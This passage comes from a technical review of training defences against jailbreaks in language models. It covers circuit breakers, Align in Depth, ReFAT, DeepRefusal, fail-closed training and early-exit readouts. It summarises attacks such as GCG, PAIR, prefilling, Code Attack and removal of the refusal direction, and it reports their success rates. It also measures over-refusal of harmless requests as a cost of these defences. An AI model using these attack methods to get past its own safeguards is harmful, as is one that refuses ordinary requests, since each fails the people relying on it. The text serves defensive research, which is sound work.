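$O_i$ divides the wrong classes at random among the exits and trains each exit to spread the probability it doesn't give to the right class only over its own share. With three exits and four classes, where class 1 is right, exit 1 might keep classes 1 and 2, exit 2 classes 1 and 3, and exit 3 classes 1 and 4. This is meant to ensure that an attack that pushes one exit towards class 2 has little effect on the others.

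The table gives average accuracy over all exits. "One exit" means the single-exit attack that does the most damage to the network as a whole, and "all exits" means an attack that targets every exit jointly.

| Test | Adversarial training only | NEO-KD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attack on one exit | 45.9% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-10, attack on all exits | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-100, attack on one exit | 27.1% | 29.0% |
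| CIFAR-100, attack on all exits | 18.1% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet, attack on one exit | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, attack on all exits | 25.6% | 30.0% |
| MNIST, no attack | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, no attack | 48.5% | 49.0% |

The gains are modest but consistent, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell little or not at all in the two datasets with published figures. In every case, attacking all the exits jointly did more damage than attacking one, so the exits were not independent enough to stop a joint attack.

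It's less clear that NEO-KD made the exits fail on different pictures. The attack's success rate fell from 24% to 20% at untargeted exits and from 77% to 61% at targeted exits. The ratio between the two hardly changed, from 0.31 to 0.33, which suggests that the network became harder to attack in general and that the exits remained about as closely linked as before. On CIFAR-10, the $O_i$ term alone lowered accuracy under the joint attack by a point, and it helped only when combined with $N_i$.

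In an experiment similar to a vote, the researchers let easy pictures leave the network early and combined the chosen exit's prediction with those of all earlier exits. With adversarial training only, this method reached at most 41.2% accuracy under the joint CIFAR-10 attack, which takes all the exits into account. Using the best single exit for every picture gave 41.4%, so combining exits did not improve accuracy under this attack.

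### What carries over to language models

No published work seems to test a defence in which several layers of a text-generating model vote on whether to refuse. In the closest work, *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) attached a classifier to each layer of BERT and ALBERT, two models that label text rather than write it. The model stops once its answer has stayed the same for a set number of consecutive layers, usually six. ALBERT became 1.57 times as fast, and its average score on a set of language tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1. Zhou and colleagues report that it also became more robust to adversarial attacks. However, their classifiers chose between labels in tasks such as judging sentiment, which are much narrower than refusing harmful requests.

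Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, attacked exits in models that generate text. They froze Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and added a small trained module after each of layers 15, 18 and 21, so that the model could produce its output from any of those layers. They then ran the GCG attack separately against each exit and the full model, using 50 harmful requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench.

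Against Llama 3, the attack succeeded on 28% of requests from both sets at full depth, but on only 4% and 2% at layer 15. Against Llama 2, the rates were 44% and 54% at full depth and 36% and 46% at layer 15, a difference of only four requests out of 50 in each set. The layer-15 exit of Llama 3 may have been safe mostly because it was weak. It scored 31% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Weakness is a less likely explanation at layer 18, where the exit nearly matched the full model on MMLU (61% against 62%) and the attack succeeded on 12% and 0% of requests.

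This suggests that some exits are harder to attack than the last layer, which would be useful in a vote. But Najmuldeen and Mousavi built a new attack for each exit and did not test how often one prompt defeats several exits, so their results can't show whether a vote would resist an attack.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) used committees of language models as judges, deciding by vote, and attacked them with instructions hidden in the text they were judging. In preliminary experiments, committees from a single model family gave much less protection than mixed ones, because their members made the same mistakes. Layers of one model have even more in common than models of one family, so a vote among layers may give even less protection.

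Text is also harder to attack with gradients than images are. An attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but has to replace a token outright, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will work. A prompt that defeats several readouts at once may therefore be harder to find. But text attacks have no equivalent of the limit of 8 colour steps, so a jailbreak can rewrite the request completely, and people can write one without using gradients. Weak search methods also make it more likely that a defence will seem safer than it is, as happened in the first tests of CrossMax.

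Another difference is that an image classifier makes one choice from a fixed list, whereas a language model chooses hundreds of tokens in turn. Early readouts are poor at predicting words, so a vote on every token would probably damage the text. A single vote on whether to refuse, taken before the answer begins, would be more practical, but it could cause over-refusal. The rule hardest to attack is to refuse whenever any readout favours refusal. Independence between readouts makes a vote hard to attack, but it also makes their false alarms add up, so if three independent readouts each favour refusing 5% of harmless requests, this rule refuses 14% of them.

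The biggest difference is that Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence uses its layer classifiers on every picture, whereas refusal training usually discards the extra readouts. Once they are discarded, any benefit has to come through the weights that the last layer depends on. The image experiments provide little evidence about that, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan added their layer classifiers to an already trained network, and every network in the NEO-KD comparisons had several exits.

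## Alternatives that change hidden states without reading tokens from them

Safety training can change a model's hidden states without reading tokens from them. Circuit breakers and similar methods apply a loss directly to the hidden states. Other methods apply the loss only to the final output, as ordinary refusal training does, but perturb the hidden states during training so that the model has to learn to refuse despite the perturbation. Researchers have tested these methods on more models and attacks than they have readout losses, so the results are a fair baseline for readout losses.

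### Circuit breakers

A model trained to refuse can still write harmful text when a prompt gets past the refusal. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove that ability by disrupting the hidden states that occur while the model writes harmful text. In principle, the method should therefore work regardless of which jailbreak was used.

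Training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. Let $h$ be the frozen copy's hidden state at some layer and position, and $h'$ the trained model's. On harmful text, the loss is

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h', h)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 at the start, when the two copies are identical, and 0 once the new state is perpendicular to the old one. Taking the maximum stops the training from pushing the state any further. On harmless text, a different loss keeps the state where it was:

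$$L_r = \lVert h' - h \rVert_2$$

At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

so nearly all the weight is on harmful text at first, and the two weights are equal by the end.

Zou and colleagues computed these losses at layers 10 and 20 of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which have 32 layers each, and put adapters in layers 0 to 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. The later layers stay frozen, as they do in LED, so they cannot learn to undo the change. But they now receive states unlike any from their training, because the loss only pushes the states away from their original values, without a target to move toward. The model therefore often produces broken text where another model would refuse.

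Llama-3 refuses most harmful requests, so a request followed by a harmful answer might not produce the hidden states that the training was meant to change. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from the harmful text and kept only the answer. The harmless text included ordinary conversations, prompts from XSTest and, for Llama-3, refusals.

The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench. The adversarially trained model is a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained against GCG. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

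| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

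The training text contained none of these attacks, although the researchers used stored attack prompts to choose the settings. MT-Bench scores fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. The protection depends on which harms the training text covers. A model trained on one category of harm resisted that category best and less similar categories less well.

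On 500 ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. These increases are small, but few ordinary requests are close to the line between harmless and harmful.

### Steering the answer towards a harmless one

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover after writing part of a harmful answer. "Depth" in the title refers to the position in the answer, not the layer. Unlike circuit breakers, which push a hidden state away from harm without specifying where it should go, this method gives the state a target.

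Each training example starts with a harmful request and a harmful answer. A language model rewrites the request to remove the harm and then answers the new version. For example, a request for help with a threatening letter might become a request for a firm but polite one. The training text consists of the harmful request, the opening of the harmful answer and then the harmless answer, as if the model being trained had switched answers partway through.

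Let $h$ be the trained model's hidden state at a token of this mixed text, $b$ the original model's state at the same token, and $s$ the original model's state when it reads only the harmless request and answer. The loss is

$$-\alpha\cos(h_c,\, s_c - b_c) - \beta\cos(h_a,\, s_a - b_a)$$

where $c$ marks the last few tokens of the harmful part and $a$ marks the tokens of the harmless answer. Another term keeps the model's states on ordinary harmless answers close to the original ones.

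The target is the difference between two states, which may not be a sensible state itself. Suppose the safe state is $s = (3, 1)$ and the other state is $b = (1, 3)$. Their difference is $(2, -2)$, and its cosine with $s$ is only 0.45, so training would still push the model's state away from $s$ even if the model had reached it exactly. Zhang and colleagues think this may be why about 0.5% of the answers contained nonsense.

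They took the states from the last layer, which feed directly into the output matrix, and trained the weights of layers 21 to 30, so the method works closer to the output than circuit breakers do. The table compares the two on Llama-3-8B. Code Attack disguises a request as a programming task, FLRT uses the model's weights to search for long prompts, and SCAV alters hidden states while the model runs.

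| Test | No defence | Circuit breakers | Align in Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Attack | 89.8% | 45.2% | 0% |
| GCG | 30.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| FLRT | 94.6% | 81.0% | 6.0% |
| SCAV | 66.9% | 59.2% | 7.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests, OR-Bench | 11.9% | 53.7% | 10.1% |
| Answers preferred to GPT-4's, AlpacaEval | 30.1% | 29.9% | 29.6% |

On Llama-2-7B, no attack succeeded against Align in Depth more than 2.9% of the time. The FLRT results are impressive because the researchers checked up to 600 answers per search and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful.

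The circuit-breaker model failed to answer more than half of the requests in OR-Bench, which sound harmful but are harmless, compared with 6.2% of those in WildChat. Zhang and colleagues counted nonsense as refusal, which is reasonable because the user gets no help either way. Circuit breakers therefore seem to do little damage to a model's usefulness on everyday requests but a lot on borderline ones.

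When Zhang and colleagues removed the term that preserves ordinary answers, the success rates of all three attacks they tried fell to 0%. The AlpacaEval score also fell to 0%, because the model could no longer write sensible text.

They also tried replacing the harmless answers with refusals. Code Attack still failed every time, but SCAV's success rate rose from 8% to 63%, and FLRT's from 2% to 76%. They suspect that a model trained on one kind of safe answer relies on a single direction in its hidden states that an attack can suppress.

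This is a concern for readout losses, which usually train the model to write a refusal. A small experiment with ordinary fine-tuning supports the concern. Code Attack succeeded 88% of the time against Llama-3 trained on refusals, and 64% of the time when the model was trained on relevant harmless answers instead. A readout loss could also use such answers, but they would be much harder for a middle layer to predict than a stock apology.

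### Refusing without the refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) computes the loss at the final output but alters the hidden states in earlier layers. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first studied four kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them shifted the hidden states of harmful prompts away from the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the direction to its usual strength, the attacks became far less successful.

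This suggests a cheap substitute for training on jailbreaks. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, removing it from a hidden state gives

$$\tilde h = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h)$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, then $\tilde h = (0, 4)$. ReFAT does this at every layer for some harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. Its full objective is to minimise

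$$-p\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x;\tilde h)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x;h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x;h)\big]$$

Here $D_r$ contains harmful requests $x$ with refusals $y$, $D_u$ contains harmless requests with helpful answers, and $p$ is the probability of removing the direction. The researchers recomputed the direction every four training steps because the model's hidden states change during training. After training, the model runs without the direction being removed.

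With $p = 0$, the objective reduces to output-only training. Yu and colleagues trained that version on the same data, the kind of comparison the LED experiments lacked. The table shows attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automated judges, and the share of safe XSTest prompts that each model answered.

| Test | Llama-3-8B: output-only | ReFAT | Mistral-7B: output-only | ReFAT | Gemma-7B: output-only | ReFAT |
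|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.9% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| GCG | 28.3% | 13.3% | 57.5% | 16.6% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.1% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 21.8% | 29.5% | 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 1.5% | 0.9% | 50.1% | 28.5% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.2% | 5.5% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 50.8% | 10.4% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
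| XSTest prompts answered | 96.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |

Although its training included no jailbreaks, ReFAT at least halved the success rates of GCG and PAIR on nearly every model without increasing over-refusal. XSTest is a slightly lenient test of over-refusal here because 150 of its prompts were in the training data. MMLU scores matched or slightly exceeded those from output-only training. ReFAT needed about 50% more forward passes and no extra backward passes, so it used far less compute than searching for attacks during training.

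Many of the GCG prompts that still worked led the model to answer in another language or in an informal dialect. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from standard English prompts, so the direction they removed may not be the one that matters for refusal in other languages or dialects.

Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparisons in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results. Later methods built on the same idea have public code, which makes them safer evidence.

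### How much damage to do

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction from randomly selected hidden states. It selects each layer with probability $p$, then removes the direction at each token in the selected layers, again with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, this changes about a quarter of the states. DeepRefusal computes the direction once, before training.

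DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which addresses the weakness that refusal often depends on the first few words. Prefilling is therefore a familiar attack for the trained model, as is removal of the refusal direction, but GCG, Code Attack and human-written jailbreaks are unfamiliar.

Varying $p$ on Llama-3-8B shows both a benefit and a drawback. The $p = 0$ version uses the same training data, including the harmful openings, but removes nothing. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench.

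| $p$ | GCG | Code Attack | Refusal direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46.7% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 14.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.8% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 49.5% |

Removing the refusal direction clearly had an effect that the training data alone did not. At $p = 0.1$, only about 1% of the states lose the direction, yet Code Attack's success rate fell by more than two thirds. Above $p = 0.5$, protection improved little and over-refusal rose quickly. Removing the direction also takes away information that the model uses to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model may fall back on cruder signs, such as alarming words.

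The harmful openings also mattered. Without them, GCG succeeded 50% of the time even at $p = 0.5$, the same rate as with the openings and no removal. Using both reduced the rate to 2%. Both changes apparently block routes that GCG can use, though these figures come from only 100 requests.

The results varied more across models. Code Attack worked 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B after DeepRefusal, compared with 86.5% before and 15.4% with circuit breakers. Llama-3's MMLU score fell by 0.2 points and its GSM8K score by 3, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. About two thirds of the MT-Bench drop also occurred with the $p = 0$ version, so most of it came from the refusal data rather than the removal.

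Xie and colleagues report that circuit breakers did much worse, cutting Llama-3's GSM8K score from 75% to 43%. The low score is probably a copying error, because the MMLU and GSM8K figures are identical to those in their row for Mistral, and Zou and colleagues measured 78.5% on GSM8K for the same kind of Llama-3 model.

### Building several routes to refusal

A model trained without one refusal direction might simply come to depend on another. Coalson and Hong tried to prevent this by repeating the process. They find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, train the model to refuse without it, look for a new direction in the retrained model, and then remove both during the next round. After $k$ rounds, the states during training are

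$$\tilde h = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far. The loss is the usual one for refusals of harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, nothing is removed, and another term keeps the model's next-word probabilities close to the original model's. The researchers ran ten rounds and kept the version that best resisted attacks on 50 separate prompts.

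They call the result fail-closed, after safety systems that deny access when a part breaks. The table averages results over five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. CAT and LAT also train a model to refuse under attack, but CAT searches for the most damaging change to the input vectors, and LAT searches for the most damaging change to the hidden states.

| Training | Average success of six attacks | XSTest prompts answered | MT-Bench |
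|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

Fail-closed training protected slightly better than LAT, though the difference could be due to chance, and it kept the model considerably more useful. Coalson and Hong report that the model answered 88.5% of harmless requests, but that figure is raised by averaging XSTest with everyday instructions that hardly any model refuses. On XSTest alone, refusals rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. Even this may understate the increase, because training used 200 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and the test used the other 50.

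There is good evidence that the repeated removal worked as intended. On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. A version trained by removing only the latest direction in each round also acquired several directions that could trigger refusal, but removing all of them raised harmful answers to 97%. Having several refusal directions is therefore not enough. They have to work independently of one another, and training produced that only when it disabled all the earlier ones.

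The redundancy has limits. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts. The researchers also searched the finished Llama-3 model for a new direction, and removing it alone still partly disabled refusal. The model then gave harmful answers 17% of the time, down from 93% for the original model.

Having several refusal directions also did not guarantee that a model would still refuse once an answer had begun. When the attacker wrote the first 5 to 25 tokens of the answer, the fail-closed Llama-3 gave harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time, although three of the other four models stayed at or below 5.5%. DeepRefusal trains on such openings, and Xie and colleagues measured a harmful-answer rate of 0.4% for it on Llama-3.

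### What stronger attackers found

Outside researchers have examined circuit breakers more closely than the other alternatives, and have broken them. A month after the method appeared, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, retested it against an attacker who can feed the model any input vectors, including ones that match no word. Their attack had a 100% success rate on both Mistral and Llama-3, compared with the 15.7% and 9.6% that the original paper had reported for this kind of attack.

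That attacker needs the model's weights, and the same test also reached 100% on three ordinary models. The test shows that the original figures were far too optimistic for such attacks, but it is little evidence about attacks by someone who can only type a prompt.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though for the majority, success rates had been near zero in their original evaluations. Against circuit breakers, attacks written in ordinary text succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The layered image classifiers had likewise shown much less protection in the corrected evaluation than in the first tests.

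Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to training on a fixed set of attacks. This doesn't fit circuit breakers very well, since Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers and deliberately avoided attack prompts. It might be better explained by a persistent attacker finding ways to produce harmful text through hidden states unlike those in training, but neither evaluation tested this.

The evaluation tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could break the defence, not how much harder the defence made the attack. Despite the 100% attack success rate, circuit breakers may still stop people who copy a known jailbreak from the internet. But a developer could not rely on them against someone who keeps trying.

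None of the other hidden-state methods described here was among the twelve. Zhang and colleagues did attack their own defence by targeting the layers they had trained, and the attack succeeded at most 7% of the time on 100 requests. Coalson and Hong ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR afresh against every trained model, which is a fairer test than reusing old prompts, but they kept the attacks' standard settings. The inventors of circuit breakers also reported low attack success rates before outsiders tested the method.

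### Comparison with a readout loss

None of these papers tests LED or any other loss on intermediate readouts, so any comparison is indirect. The methods differ in what lowers their loss and where.

| Method | Where the loss applies | What lowers it | Layers trained | Usual response to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout loss | Predictions at several depths | Refusal words at each depth | Varies | Refusal |
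| Circuit breakers | Hidden states at layers 10 and 20 | Losing the old direction | 0 to 20 | Often broken text |
| Align in Depth | Hidden states after the last layer | Moving from harmful towards safe | 21 to 30 | Harmless answer |
| ReFAT | Final output, one direction removed at every layer | Refusal words | All | Refusal |
| DeepRefusal | Final output, one direction removed at random | Refusal words | Adapters | Refusal |
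| Fail-closed | Final output, several directions removed at every layer | Refusal words | All | Refusal |

Zou and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct comparison. They trained a probe, a small network that recognises harmful text from hidden states, at layer 16 of Mistral and the last layer of Llama-3, and replaced the answer with a refusal as soon as the probe flagged a token. They set the probe's threshold so that it disturbed about as many WildChat requests as circuit breakers did. Over five tests, the average success rate on Mistral was 14.3% with the probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers, down from 80.6% for the original model. On Llama-3 the rates were 6.8% and 3.1%, down from 32.6%.

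A probe is a readout, so this suggests that reading a model's middle layers can give most of the protection that changing them does. But the probe had an easier test, because the attackers didn't know it was there. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacks adapted to the defense got past separate detectors 71% to more than 90% of the time, and combining several safeguards did not stop them. A vote among readouts would face the same kind of attacker. The probe experiment also doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't test how training with a readout loss would affect the model.

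For a model that always runs all its layers, the evidence is stronger for removing the refusal direction during training than for adding readouts to the loss. Models trained with ReFAT and DeepRefusal each resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better than models given output-only training on the same data. In a similar comparison by Azizi and colleagues, random-depth training showed no such advantage at full depth.

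The fail-closed experiments suggest a reason. A readout loss trains several layers to produce a refusal, but it doesn't prevent them all from relying on the same direction. A jailbreak that suppresses this direction early in the model could defeat every readout at once, just as removing the ten directions defeated the model that had never learned to refuse without them. An easy test would be to remove the refusal direction from a model trained with a readout loss and see whether any layer still produces a refusal.

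A readout loss has two possible advantages. It trains early exits directly, whereas the methods that remove directions score only the last layer's words. It could also give circuit breakers a target for harmful states. Zou and colleagues suggested moving these states towards a refusal direction, or towards the token that ends an answer, but left this for later work. A refusal readout at layer 20 would serve a similar purpose and might replace some of the broken text with an intelligible refusal.

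## What training every layer to predict text does to ordinary ability

Intermediate-layer refusal training could make a model worse at ordinary tasks, either because the model learns to refuse or because of the extra demand on its middle layers. Most refusal experiments measure the two effects together, so either could explain, for example, why LED lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 7.08. Early-exit research helps to separate them because it trains middle layers to predict ordinary text without teaching refusals. The best-documented case is LayerSkip, which Elhoushi and colleagues introduced in April 2024 and had extended to Llama 3 by that October.

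### How LayerSkip trains every layer

LayerSkip applies the model's single output matrix to every layer's hidden state and scores each prediction against the real next token. If $J_\ell$ is the cross-entropy at layer $\ell$, the loss at training step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{\sum_{\ell} C_{t,\ell}\, e_\ell\, J_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} C_{t,\ell}\, e_\ell}$$

where $C_{t,\ell}$ is 1 if the exit at layer $\ell$ is on at that step and 0 if it is off. In a model with $L$ layers, the weights are

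$$e_\ell = s\,\frac{\ell(\ell-1)}{2} \;\; (\ell < L), \qquad e_L = (L-1) + s\,\frac{(L-1)(L-2)}{2}$$

The setting $s$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the early layers count. For Llama 2 7B the researchers used 0.2, which gives layer 8 a weight of 5.6, layer 16 a weight of 24 and layer 32 a weight of 124.

Elhoushi and colleagues found that keeping every exit on at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, though they give no figures. They tried two schedules to avoid these problems. The rotating schedule turns on every $R$-th layer and shifts the selection by one layer at each step. With $R = 8$, a 32-layer model trains four exits at a time. For the 40-layer Llama 2 13B they used $R = 39$ and $s = 0.1$, so usually only one early exit was on. If the last layer's loss stays on throughout, which the paper does not state outright, an exit at layer 20 gets about 14%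 of the weight. The gradual schedule starts from the last layer and adds one exit at a time until all are on halfway through training.

LayerSkip also uses layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training so that the model relies less on the later ones. The chance of skipping layer $\ell$ is

$$p_\ell = p_{\max}\left(2^{(\ell-1)/(L-1)} - 1\right)$$

The probability of skipping a layer during training rises from 0 at the first layer to $p_{\max}$ at the last. With $p_{\max} = 0.1$ in a 32-layer model, training skips layer 16 about 4% of the time. When the researchers trained a model from scratch, they also raised these probabilities as training went on.

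### What happened to the last layer

The table shows scores at full depth before and after further training with LayerSkip, on 52 billion tokens for the Llama 2 models and 419 billion for Llama 3 8B. HellaSwag tests common sense and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
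|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.0 → 43.1 | 55.2 → 53.7 | 66.5 → 60.5 | 31.2 → 24.8 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 → 56.6 | 60.1 → 60.3 | 60.0 → 59.2 | 47.2 → 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 → 56.8 | 66.2 → 66.3 | 65.5 → 62.5 | 36.1 → 31.3 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 4.32 → 4.30 | 3.97 → 3.98 | 5.63 → 5.38 | 8.52 → 8.38 |

Training every layer to predict text reduced the ordinary ability of the Llama 2 models only slightly, but it reduced that of the Llama 3 models considerably. Llama 3 8B fell from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K, and the 1B model's MMLU score fell to the level of random guessing. The training did make the middle layers much better at predicting text. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 1,900 to 8.1.

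Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's performance dropped more because its middle layers started out much worse at predicting text, which they link to its longer pretraining. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of text, its last layer improved but its middle layer got much worse at prediction, unless they included the exit loss.

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) also found that newer models tend to settle on their predictions later. The study used an idealised exit rule that is given how closely each layer's prediction matches the final one. When MMLU accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 5%, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. Instruction tuning delayed the predictions further. OpenAI's newer GPT-OSS-20B was an exception and could skip 7.3%. But for many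 current models, a loss on a middle-layer readout would probably have to change the hidden states more than it did in Llama 2.

Some of Llama 3's losses may come from the new training data rather than the exits. The comparison can't separate the two, because it uses the original models rather than copies that had the same further training without exits. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell by six points, but it got better at predicting Wikipedia at full depth. If the exits had badly disrupted the last layer, its text prediction should have got worse too.

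The fine-tuning experiments are fairer, because the researchers trained a second copy of each model on the same data without LayerSkip. Llama 1 7B did almost equally well on code with and without it. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to turn everyday requests into structured commands, LayerSkip lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 85.9% to 82.9%. That experiment used $s = 1$, the strongest setting for early layers. Two models trained from scratch with LayerSkip on 26 billion tokens did slightly worse than their controls on some tasks and better on others.

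An average over several tests can hide a large drop on one of them. Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Balcony*, retested the released LayerSkip models at full depth and found that the average of five tests fell by 0.5 points for Llama 2 7B and 1.1 for Llama 3 8B. But Llama 3's MMLU score fell by 5.4 points, while three of its other four scores stayed level or rose.

Layer dropout may also account for some of the decline in ordinary ability. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Don't Drop Dropout*, using models trained from scratch without an exit loss. In a 906-million-parameter model, dropout with a maximum rate of 0.2 raised the final loss by 1.34% when the rates increased during training, as in LayerSkip, but lowered it by 0.06% when they decreased. Dropout alone also made early exits more accurate, so a developer could make middle layers easier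 to read without training their readouts.

### The conflict between a readout and later layers

Normally, a middle layer's hidden state only has to carry the information that later layers need, including information that later attention steps use at other positions in the text. A readout loss also requires the same vector to give a high score to the correct next token. The loss therefore penalizes information at layer 16 that raises the score of a wrong token, even if that information is useful to layer 25.

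*Deep Feature Surgery* (2024), a paper on image classifiers, describes the conflict in terms of gradients. The weights in layer $i$ affect every exit from that layer onwards, so they receive the sum of those exits' gradients:

$$g_i = \sum_{k \ge i} w_k\, g_i^{(k)}$$

Here $g_i^{(k)}$ is the gradient from exit $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that exit's loss. Suppose the last layer's loss would move an early parameter by +1 and a middle exit's loss would move it by −0.6. If both losses have weight 1, the update is +0.4, less than half of what the last layer's loss alone would produce. If the middle exit's loss has weight 0.1 instead, the update is +0.94.

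The gradients can also point in similar directions, in which case the extra loss may help. Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) found both outcomes in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*. They compared three ways of adding exits: training only the exits on a finished network, training the network and exits together from the start, and adding exits to a finished network and then training both. The table shows accuracy when the model has enough computation to use every layer. ViT and ResNet are image classifiers, and BERT sorted messages by topic.

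| Model and data | Network frozen | Exits from the start | Exits added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T, ImageNet | 71.61% | 68.39% | 71.20% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 73.79% | 74.17% | 75.88% |
| BERT, newsgroup messages | 85.69% | 84.41% | 85.25% |
| Pretrained ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 89.95% | 87.85% | 88.23% |

The frozen networks show roughly what each model can do without interference from its exits. Delaying the exits removed most of the performance loss for ViT-T, and for ResNet-34 the exits improved the full network. The last row is closest to refusal training, which also starts from a pretrained model. In that row, the exits lowered performance by about two points, and delaying them barely helped.

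### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Low weights on early exits help the last layer, but partly by making the early exits worse. When Kubaty and colleagues made the weights rise with depth, a network trained with exits from the start gained 1.06 points at full computation and lost 1.7 points at a quarter of it. When exit training started late, the gain was only 0.25 points, so low weights and a late start seem to do much the same thing. *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024) combined the two in language models. Exit losses hurt the final output when they were part of the main training, but not when the researchers added them afterwards with low weights.

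The evidence for training only a few randomly chosen layers at a time is weaker. This method saves computation, and LayerSkip's rotating schedule is similar, but Elhoushi and colleagues do not report how much accuracy the rotation preserves. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) found that models trained with a loss on every loop predicted text better than models trained at randomly sampled depths, at every size tested. The models could stop early in that comparison, so it is weak evidence about accuracy at full depth.

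A separate head for each exit can do part of the conversion into words, so the hidden state has to do less of it. Jamialahmadi and colleagues froze the whole model, which left its final output unchanged, and trained one extra transformer layer at each exit to imitate that output. Their exits also performed better than LayerSkip's. At the earliest exit of Llama 3 8B, about halfway through the model, the average score was 63.2, compared with 56.3 for LayerSkip.

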